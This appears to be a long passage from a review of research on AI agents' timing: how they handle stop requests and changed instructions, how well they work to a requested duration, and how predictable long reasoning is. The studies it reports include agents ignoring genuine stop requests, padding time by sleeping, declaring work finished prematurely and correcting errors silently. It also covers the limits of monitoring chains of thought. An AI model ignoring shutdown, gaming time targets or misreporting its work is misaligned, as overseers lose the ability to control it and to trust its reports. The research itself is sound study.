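| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Models that ignored more genuine requests tended to ignore the fake ones too, so some distrust of interruptions is useful. A model that can't check the source of a request risks either ignoring a genuine one or obeying a fake one. The signature check largely solved this problem for Fable 5, but some models kept going even after confirming that a request was genuine.

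One of the six genuine requests warned the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget and told it to stop immediately. Without the signature check, models ignored this request more often than any other, in 31.1% of cases on Terminal-Bench 2. Kimi K3 hurried to finish its work instead of stopping, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A budget limit enforced by the harness is therefore more reliable than a warning.

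Biyani and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and blocked the commands that models proposed, so the tests measure only whether a model agrees to stop. The harness would still have to end any running commands, as Joshi's test shows.

### Changing the task midway

Users often want an agent to change direction rather than stop. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this by adding, correcting or withdrawing a requirement about 60% of the way through each of 165 web tasks. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, while Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the interruption.

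In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a new starting point. In the unsuccessful run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the form and recalculated. To handle an update, an agent must correct what it has already entered or changed, as well as its reasoning.

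The new requirement increased reasoning but changed the average number of actions by less than one in either direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 1,700 more tokens per task. Zou and colleagues compared these runs only with runs that never received the update, so their results don't show how often the agents would have succeeded if they had known the full request from the start. Some of the failures may have nothing to do with the interruption.

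If a new instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done, the agent may have to undo it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that software can always delete part of an agent's context, but can reverse its effects on the world only in part. They sort actions into four classes:

- Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- Creating a file is exactly reversible, because the agent can delete it.
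- Booking a ticket can be compensated for, by cancelling and paying a fee.
- A settled payment is irreversible.

Zhai and colleagues' method looks for the earliest action in the last two classes that conflicts with the new instruction. The agent goes back to just before that action, keeping all its earlier work, then undoes or compensates for what followed and plans again from there. They tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

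| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Steps discarded | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |
| Add it and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |

Going back to the point of conflict worked about as well as starting again and discarded far fewer steps, but used more tokens, so it is most useful when actions are hard to repeat or undo. It discarded less than one step on average, which suggests that the new instruction usually arrived right after the action it contradicted. If the instruction arrived later, there would be more steps to undo.

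Researchers disagree about which class an action belongs in. Zhai and colleagues say an agent can compensate for a sent email by sending a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put any message to outsiders in their least reversible class, because deleting it doesn't make the readers forget it. They rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they put 115 in that class. Sufi's AI-assisted review of 148 of these draft ratings changed 73, moving 67 of them to a less reversible class.

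A file may be hard to restore even if a copy was saved. If a colleague has edited the file since the agent did, putting the old copy back erases the colleague's work along with the agent's. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a procedure that compared the versions could remove the agent's change and keep the colleague's when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but it left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

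## Asking agents to work for a set time

A user can tell an agent in advance how long to work instead of interrupting it, for example by asking it to keep improving a program for an hour. An enforced cap can stop an agent that runs over, but it can't make the agent keep working until the hour is up. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents work for as long as a user asks, whether they can forecast how long a task will take them, and whether they can estimate afterwards how long it took.

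### Why a language model has no clock

*ChronoState* (2026) notes that the position information in a transformer, the standard design for language models, covers only the order of the tokens. It doesn't show how many seconds passed between them.

A model could in theory work out how long it has been writing from the length of its own text. If it has written n tokens at v tokens per second, the answer is n/v seconds. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires the model to know its own speed, which depends on hardware and other conditions that the model can't see. In an example from *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), writing 200 tokens of code takes 4 seconds on a data-center processor, 8 through an online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card. The token count also leaves out time spent waiting for tools.

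An agent therefore has to infer the time from its context or look it up with a tool. Test programs often report how long they ran, file listings include dates, and an agent that can run commands can check the computer's clock. An agent may also pick up a wrong figure from its context. *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier post on the AgentTime project, describes a team of agents in which one claimed "80+ minutes" of work after 74 minutes. Another confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

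### How AgentTime works

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, software engineering, web research and training small language models. Each agent attempted each task three times from scratch and was asked to work for a different length of time on each attempt. Each duration was usually four times as long as the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes for a science question. Across all tasks, the durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The shortest might be too short to finish a task, and the longest could be far more than it needed.

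The only instruction about time, at the end of the prompt, was to work for the full period and do the task as well as possible. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and didn't prompt agents to continue if they stopped early. They ended a run only if it reached twice the longest duration requested for that task. Every agent could check the time, but the official timer ran outside its container, where the agent couldn't see or change it.

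Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. All three used maximum reasoning effort.

### Which agents kept to the time

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
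| Typical factor by which a run missed the request | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The last row compares runs of the same task, because longer requests tended to go with harder tasks, which take longer anyway. It comes from fitting the relationship

running time ∝ (requested time)^β

Doubling the requested time doubles the running time if β is 1 and has no effect if β is 0. Fable's β was 0.24, Sol's was 0.58 and Astra's was 0.90. At those values, requesting 16 times as long would multiply Fable's running time by about 1.9 (16^0.24) and Astra's by about 12.1 (16^0.90).

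Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, such as optimization, where there is always something left to improve. Fable's β was 0.77 on five benchmarks of this kind and 0.16 on the other 13. On one optimization problem, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

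Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests. An agent asked to work for 75 seconds must finish within four seconds of that target to count as on time, which is difficult when a single step can take longer than four seconds. Maximum reasoning effort probably made these requests harder to meet.

Fable's different harness could have explained its results, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. They used 34 of the tasks and requested working times of up to 80 minutes.

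| | On time in Claude Code | On time in Codex | β in Claude Code | β in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5 of 98 runs | 1 of 98 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 of 98 | 60 of 98 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

In either harness, switching from Fable to Astra raised β by about 0.7, while switching harnesses changed it by about 0.15, so most of the gap in β comes from the model. Swapping the harness did make Astra finish on time less often, although the outside service that carried the swapped runs may have caused part of that drop.

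A clock doesn't help an agent that checks it too late. In one of the swapped runs, Fable had 75 seconds for a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

Each agent attempted each task only once per requested duration, and all the requests used the same wording. The differences between the three agents are too large for chance to explain, but the result on any single task could easily change if the agent tried again.

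### Forecasting and remembering a run's length

To test forecasting, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long a task would take it, then had it do the task in a separate session with no requested duration.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 13 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
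| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical factor by which a forecast missed | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. Garikaparthi had found larger overestimates in older models, with median forecasts too long by a factor of 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o. Most of the tasks in that study took seconds, so the figures don't show how much forecasting has improved.

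Astra's forecasts were off by a factor of almost three, but when asked to work for a set time, it typically came within a factor of 1.18. An agent can meet a requested time by checking a clock as it works, but to forecast its time, it has to know in advance how much work it will do.

Agents found it much easier to estimate how long a run had taken after it ended, as long as the session record contained clues about the time. The researchers asked agents how long they had taken on 23 finished runs. Agents with a tool that reported elapsed time were almost exactly right. Even without that tool, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07, and agents often searched their own records for clock readings.

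When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other time cues from the record, Sol's typical miss rose to a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions, and without them the factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The edited record also left out the models' encrypted reasoning, which may have shown how much they had thought. On a science question, where an agent does little besides think, losing that reasoning could matter as much as losing the timestamps.

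### Filling the time and using it well

An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified 158 of Astra's runs from their timestamped records. In 14 of them, Astra appeared to finish the task and then "slept" by running a command that only waits. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. The 14 sleeping runs made up 29% of the 49 reviewed runs in which Astra worked on a task with tools and finished on time.

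Fable was still working near the end in all four of its on-time runs of this kind, but it also padded some answers. When asked to work on one science question for 75 seconds, it had its answer after about 20, then kept checking the clock until the time was up.

Asking agents to work longer usually didn't improve their scores. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score stayed the same on nearly two thirds of tasks and rose on only about a quarter. Some gains were large, though. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

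Stopping early can therefore be sensible even when it breaks the instruction. Once an agent has settled a multiple-choice question, more computation has little value, and someone who asks for 20 minutes of work probably wants a good answer more than 20 minutes of activity. Sleeping only delays the answer, while rechecking costs money and can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The agent could stop and say it has finished early, and the user could ask for more. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko think the agent should use all the requested time when the work is open-ended.

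This argument assumes that the agent can tell when it has finished. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Long-Horizon Scaling*. They studied 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent stopped by itself, at a median of 32% of the budget. The agent claimed the work was complete at nearly 87% of these stops and mentioned time at only 3.4%.

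Zheng and colleagues compared runs that stopped with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and were still working. The runs that were still working gained another 4.8 points out of 100, on average, by the deadline. Agents tended to stop just after submitting a piece of work, even if it hadn't improved their score. The researchers calculated that if the harness had started a fresh run each time an agent quit, the average score would have been 4.4 points higher within the same time budget.

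*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a more obvious mistake, in which an agent that could check its remaining time declared a research project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper.

A stated time limit can also affect the quality of an agent's work even when the agent finishes early. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with no pass mark and between 4 and 18 hours for each. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four. None of the four-hour runs reached the limit. Opus had evidently planned its work around the stated time and stopped too soon when it was given four hours.

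Every model that Cole and colleagues tested at several time limits scored higher with more time. AgentTime's mostly unchanged scores therefore apply more to tasks with a definite end than to open-ended engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 used between 82% and 88% of each limit, though the longest was 128 times the shortest. This fits with how the older Fable 5.1 responded more to requests to work for a set time when the work was open-ended, although a limit is not quite the same as a request to fill the time. Working longer didn't always help, since some agents kept going after producing their best aircraft design and submitted a worse one.

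### Negotiating against a clock

An agent with a deadline has to change what it does as time runs out, as well as stop on time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the manager and one as the candidate. The copies had to agree on several issues, such as salary and start date, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute.

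Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told only the total time. When each message also gave the seconds left, they reached a deal in 32%. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, they reached a deal in 98% to 100%.

The model could negotiate, and it had enough messages to do so. When told only the total time, the two sides exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than the five that were enough under a message limit. Their offers were about as generous whether or not they saw the time left, but they accepted offers much more often when they saw it.

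The lack of a clock doesn't fully explain this failure. The prompt told the models how fast their messages used up time, so they could have estimated the elapsed time from the conversation. An average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds. Repeated warnings that the deadline was approaching, with no number, produced even more deals than the countdown. The models may therefore have needed a reminder to act on the deadline as well as information about it.

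In follow-up tests, Sehgal and colleagues told some models to work out how much time had passed and how much was left before writing each message. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Told only the total time | Told to track the time | Told the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

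Tracking the time helped GPT-5.1 more than the countdown did, but it didn't help GPT-5-mini at all. The models tested are older, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made almost no deals in the main experiment even when it knew the time left, so its results are little evidence of how well it keeps time. The study also didn't compare the models with people, who might do badly too if they heard the deadline only once and had no clock.

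### Training a model to use a time budget

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that agents could learn to control their running time if training rewarded it, but warn that a sense of time could help agents behave in unwanted ways. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had already trained a small model to work within time limits. Their model had a stated limit and a timer it could check, whereas Schneider and colleagues used games that kept moving while the model reasoned.

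Ma and colleagues measure an agent's budget in seconds because tokens don't account for slow tools. If an agent takes N steps, its total time is

t = Σ (writing time in step i + tool time in step i), taken over all N steps

When tools are slow, an agent can use them only a few times and should plan each use carefully. When they are fast, it may do better to think less and try more things. The best model size can also depend on tool speed. In a text adventure with no added delay and a time limit of 50 to 120 seconds, Qwen3-8B beat the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters because it could make more moves. When each move took about 50 seconds, the 32-billion-parameter model did best in all four games tested.

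To train Qwen3-8B, Ma and colleagues first had it imitate larger models, including examples of solving problems within a time limit. They then used reinforcement learning with the following reward, where T is the limit:

- An answer after the limit earns nothing.
- A wrong answer within the limit earns a small fixed reward.
- A correct answer within the limit earns the fixed reward, a reward for being correct, and a bonus of λ · sin(πt / 2T), where λ sets the size of the bonus.

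The bonus rises with the time used, but it levels off near the deadline. An answer at half the limit earns 71% of the full bonus, and an answer at 90% earns 99%. This reward could teach a model to waste time on problems it has already solved. In one published example, though, the trained model had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder, checked the timer twice, and answered after 1.36 seconds.

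The researchers limited the model to 75% of the time a problem normally took. The table shows the percentage of answers that arrived on time.

| Training | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Imitation, then the timed reward | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

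Most of the improvement came from imitation, and ordinary reinforcement learning undid much of it in mathematics. The timed reward preserved the improvement and added a little on the two harder tests. After the full training, 53.3% of the AIME answers arrived within the time limit, but only 33.3% were correct, up from 26.7% before training.

Longer limits improved scores in the adventure games, where an agent earns points by continuing to explore. Longer limits made little difference when agents wrote a machine-learning program, because the first few versions largely determined the result.

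## Why a long chain of reasoning is hard to predict

In a December 2024 talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, predicted that reasoning would make AI systems much harder to predict. "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes," he said (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). If he is right, longer reasoning also makes it harder for a stopping rule to estimate what further reasoning would produce.

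### What Sutskever claimed

Sutskever contrasted reasoning with intuition. In the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he said earlier deep learning was very predictable because it had essentially copied human gut feeling, the processing people do in about a tenth of a second. A person would presumably react to the same input in much the same way, so the output is seldom surprising. As an example of reasoning, he pointed to the best chess programs, whose moves even the best human players can't predict. Dastin adds the example of AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol baffled experts, and which went on to win the match.

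Sutskever offered no measurements and didn't define "unpredictable". In the fuller transcript in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, he expects the same future systems to understand things from limited data and "not get confused", so he wasn't forecasting more mistakes.

Several things about a long chain of reasoning could be unpredictable. Suppose the coding agent from the first section works on the login bug twice, starting from the same files.

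| What may differ | How two runs might differ |
|---|---|
| Wording | They make the same point in different sentences |
| Route | One suspects the password check first, the other the session timer |
| Final answer | They blame different lines of code |
| Action | One edits auth.ts, the other edits the test file |
| Quality of the outcome | Customers can log in after one run but not after the other |

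A difference in one row doesn't always lead to a difference in the next. Two runs can take different routes to the same edit, or make different edits that work equally well. In Sutskever's chess example, the result is usually predictable even though the moves are not.

### How one different token changes the rest

Each token a model generates becomes part of its input, so once two runs draw different tokens, their probabilities for all later tokens differ too. If two runs that have matched so far agree on the next token with probability q, they match for n tokens with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.999, they match for 5,000 tokens only about 0.7% of the time, and on average they first differ after about 1,000 tokens.

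An agreement rate of 0.999 at every step requires the model to give its most likely token a probability of about 0.9995, because two independent draws both produce a token of probability p with probability p². Real chains are less even. The next token is nearly certain for long stretches, but occasionally two or more continuations are plausible.

This calculation concerns length and applies equally to a 5,000-token short story. Sutskever's claim is therefore almost certainly true of the wording produced by any system that writes more when it reasons more, but the cause is the amount of text, not anything special about reasoning.

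Different wording can still lead to the same answer. Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, point out that a model can express one step, such as working out a weekly total, in a vast number of ways. Their theory assumes that this number grows exponentially with the tokens available. Different methods can also reach the same result, as when factoring and the quadratic formula both give x = −2. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models varied in how they reasoned even when their answers were consistent.

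Feedback sometimes makes a chain more predictable as it grows. A language model can fall into a loop, repeating a phrase because it has already repeated it. How easily it escapes depends on the temperature T, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides each token's score by T before converting the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature favors the leading token. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, shows that at low temperatures the chance of leaving a loop during one repetition is roughly

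P(leave) ≈ m · e^(−Δ/T)

where Δ is the smallest gap in score between the loop's next token and an alternative, and m is the number of alternatives with that gap. With one alternative and a gap of 5, the chance is about 0.7% at a temperature of 1 and 0.005% at 0.5. In GPT-2, an early language model, the gap widened with each repetition and then leveled off. When Farid ran a small Qwen3 reasoning model on school arithmetic below its recommended temperature, it rethought the same step until its budget ran out. Such a chain is easy to predict and useless.

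### Different runs without random sampling

Software can remove the random draw by always choosing the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. This should make the same prompt produce the same text every time, but it often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition.

Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a processor adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is too small to raise the total above 1. The order can change with the type and number of processors and with the batch size, which is the number of requests they handle together.

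*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of these differences by running models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The table gives the standard deviations of accuracy (in percentage points) and answer length (in tokens) across the 12 setups on two mathematics tests.

| Model and number format | AIME accuracy | AIME length | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 length |
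|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), BF16 | 9.2 | 9,190 | 1.0 | 2,774 |
| The same model, 32-bit | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no long reasoning), BF16 | 1.7 | 211 | 0.8 | 53 |

The reasoning model's output lengths varied far more than the other model's, partly because its chains were much longer. In one example, the tokens "know" and "have" were almost tied. "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, while "have" led by 0.01 percentage points on another. A rounding error that would normally be harmless was enough to change how the chain continued.

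The accuracy figures are less alarming. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so 9.2 points is fewer than three of them. On MATH-500, accuracy varied by one point while the length of a typical answer varied by thousands of tokens, which suggests that the route was much less stable than the overall score. (The same score can still hide changes in which problems the model solved.)

Online services process requests from many users in groups, so the text a user gets may depend on how busy the server is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this as a main reason commercial models give varying answers. Specially written software can make repeated runs identical down to the last bit, but someone who hasn't run the prompt yet still doesn't know what the model will write.

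### Whether the divergence is chaos

In mathematics, a chaotic system follows a fixed rule with no randomness and stays within bounds, yet tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially. If two runs start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d(t) ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

until it is about as large as the system allows. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is positive in a chaotic system. If λ is 0.1, a difference of one millionth grows to 1 in about 138 steps. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely delays this by only 69 steps, which is why better instruments extend weather forecasts so slowly.

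Drawing tokens at random can make two runs differ even if the model isn't chaotic. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) removed this randomness by using greedy decoding. They ran a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, added a tiny random change to the numbers that represent the prompt, and compared the model's internal states in the altered runs.

In about 90% of pairs, the runs wrote identical text at first, and the hidden difference between them could even shrink. Then one token differed and the runs separated rapidly. When Jaca and colleagues limited how much of the earlier text the model could use, some runs never separated, because the altered prompt was out of range while the texts were still identical. The earlier text therefore carries the difference forward, as the feedback explanation predicts.

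Jaca and colleagues interpret their results as signs of a system near the edge of chaos, but the results don't establish chaos in the technical sense. The distance grew in jumps, so exponential curves fitted it poorly, and the researchers say they couldn't make a robust overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. A near-tie between two tokens can produce a jump without any exponential growth beforehand. The study compared the paths of the runs rather than the correctness of the answers, so it can't show whether the model reached different conclusions.

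The evidence of chaos is much stronger in a system similar, but not identical, to ordinary text generation. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) kept the prompt fixed and repeatedly fed the model an average of all tokens' numerical representations, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. Because this average changes smoothly, Jones could calculate how fast small differences grow.

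In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, some settings gave positive exponents and others gave a repeating loop of text. On one detailed map of settings for the smallest model, 30% met Jones's test for chaos. Jones ran a sample of these for 100,000 steps, and about a quarter settled into a loop, so apparent chaos was sometimes temporary. Rounding mattered mainly in the chaotic cases. Changing only how the software grouped the runs into batches changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic runs, but only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

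Jones stresses that ordinary generation, in which the text keeps growing, is a different system. Farid lists the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation, which nobody has measured, as an open problem. Long chains of thought are sensitive to small differences, but it's not known whether they are chaotic.

### What happens after an error

For most users, a change in the reasoning matters only if it leads to a worse result. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first part of a worked solution to a school arithmetic problem, sometimes altered, and had them finish it. The solutions came from a standard dataset, not from the models' own reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with finishing the unaltered solution.

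| Alteration | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | −18.0 | −58 | +1 |
| Changed units | −8.6 | −33 | −2 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | +1 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | −0.4 | −6 | +1 |

Each model's figure comes from 100 problems, so a change of one or two points isn't meaningful. The results for changed units are doubtful because many questions didn't say which unit the answer should be in. But wrong arithmetic clearly ruined most of the smallest models' answers and hardly affected several of the large ones.

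In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more, and gives away half of the total. The altered solution gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini used the wrong total and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the altered solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash flagged this as a typo, recalculated, and got the right answer.

This experiment measures accuracy after one large error. It doesn't test for chaos, which would require measuring how very small errors grow. In the buttons problem, the error shrank from two buttons to one, but the answer was still wrong.

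von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did disrupt models' own reasoning. They cut the chains of nine open-weight reasoning models at five points, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations from each altered chain. The changes included a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters, and the beginning of a chain of thought about something else entirely.

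The models nearly always recovered, meaning that most of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Early disruptions did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better. But every model had already solved all the test problems, so the results may overstate how well models recover on problems near the limit of their ability.

Recovering from a disruption could make the chain more than three times as long. The disruption may therefore leave the answer unchanged but make the time and cost much harder to predict, which matters a lot to an agent with a deadline.

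Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" were central to recovery. In the interruption tests by Wu and colleagues, however, doubt made models reject genuine corrections from users. A tendency to question new text makes a chain of thought resistant to useful updates as well as errors.

### Why no shortcut works for every computation

If a provider makes runs perfectly repeatable, anyone with a copy of the model can predict a run by carrying it out beforehand. This takes as much computation as the run itself, so it hardly helps someone decide whether the run is worthwhile. A forecast is useful only if it takes less computation than what it predicts, and no method can achieve this for every computation.

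The best-known limit of this kind is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. This doesn't directly affect an agent with an enforced budget, because a cap of, say, 50,000 tokens guarantees that the chain ends, and running it up to the cap shows how it ends.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, covers computations that are certain to end. Let f(n) and g(n) be time limits for inputs of length n. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) · log f(n), and both limits are reasonably easy to compute, then programs can solve some yes-or-no problems within g(n) steps but not within f(n). For example, they can solve some problems in about n³ steps but not in n².

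The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a forecaster could use far fewer than t steps to predict the yes-or-no answer of any program with a time limit of t steps. A programmer could then write a contrary program that runs the forecaster on the contrary program's own code and gives the opposite answer. Because the forecaster is fast, the contrary program finishes within its limit, and the forecast is wrong. So no forecaster can be both much faster than the programs it forecasts and right about all of them.

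None of this shows that a particular language model is unpredictable. The contrary program is built only to make the forecaster wrong, and there's no reason to think that a model fixing a login bug resembles it. Many long computations have shortcuts. A program that adds every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 needs a million steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 immediately. The theorem also doesn't rule out a forecaster that is right 99% of the time. And it describes how running time grows with input length, whereas a given model with a given token cap is a single finite case.

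Whether a good forecast exists for a given model therefore has to be tested. Jones found some shortcuts even in a system that can be chaotic. Close to certain settings, the loop stays near a repeating pattern for a while before moving away, and Jones used the model's derivatives to predict how long it would stay. In 42 of 48 cases, the prediction was within one cycle of the measured time. StreamStop also makes a prediction each time it cuts off a chain of thought, because it assumes that full reasoning would have led to the same action.

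### Predicting the result without the moves

Someone who plays against a strong chess program can be almost sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. In fact, anyone who could always predict the program's next move could play as well as the program. Chess ratings forecast results from past results alone. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

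E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As a program gets stronger, its moves may well become stranger, but the result of the game becomes easier to predict.

The same can happen with reasoning. If longer reasoning raises a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 60% to 95%, the chance that two independent runs are both right rises from 36% to 90%, even though their chains are longer and less likely to match. Someone who doesn't know the answer still can't predict what the model will write, but can be more confident that it will be right. The reverse happens where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, as it did on Gema and colleagues' counting questions. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the remaining errors become more erratic.

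Training can also make conclusions more stable. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever route the model takes. This favors chains that return to the right answer after a detour. The recoveries that von Recum and colleagues observed fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't compare models before and after such training. The effect should be weaker for open-ended work, such as designing an aircraft, where different runs have no single right answer to return to.

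The chess comparison has another weakness for agents. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, and the developers built the program to win. A user who asks a capable agent to make the login tests pass can be fairly sure that it will succeed, but the agent could either repair the code or rewrite the tests. Its ability alone doesn't determine which it will do, though the user cares about the difference.

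### What overseers can do instead of forecasting

An overseer who can't foresee what an agent will do on a particular run can run it many times in a test environment and estimate how often it does each thing. If the agent does something harmful with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs in 1% of runs, there is about a 95% chance of seeing it within 300 runs. If it occurs in one run in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time, yet a million runs in ordinary use would produce about 100 cases. Repeated runs also can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time unless someone knows the right result. For benchmark scores, Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several randomly sampled runs and reporting the spread, because a single run can mislead.

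Overseers can also read the chain of thought as the model writes it, so they don't have to predict it. If an agent fixing the login bug writes that it will delete the failing test, a person or a monitoring program can stop it before it acts. But this depends on whether the text reflects the computation that produces the action.

When von Recum and colleagues altered models' chains of reasoning, the rest of the reasoning changed, which suggests that the models were using the text, at least in part. But rewording a chain while preserving its meaning lowered accuracy, and the rewording tended to remove expressions of doubt. The exact words therefore affected the result in a way that someone reading only for meaning could miss.

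Other evidence is less encouraging. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* cites experiments by Lanham and colleagues in which written chains often failed to reflect the actual decision process. Aravindan and Kejriwal cite two benchmarks, ProcessBench and DeltaBench, in which correct final answers frequently came with serious errors in the reasoning. In a milder case from their own tests, Mistral Large received the solution with 40 − 7 = 89 and wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes. It then used the right figure without identifying the wrong one, so a reader would not know what it had found.

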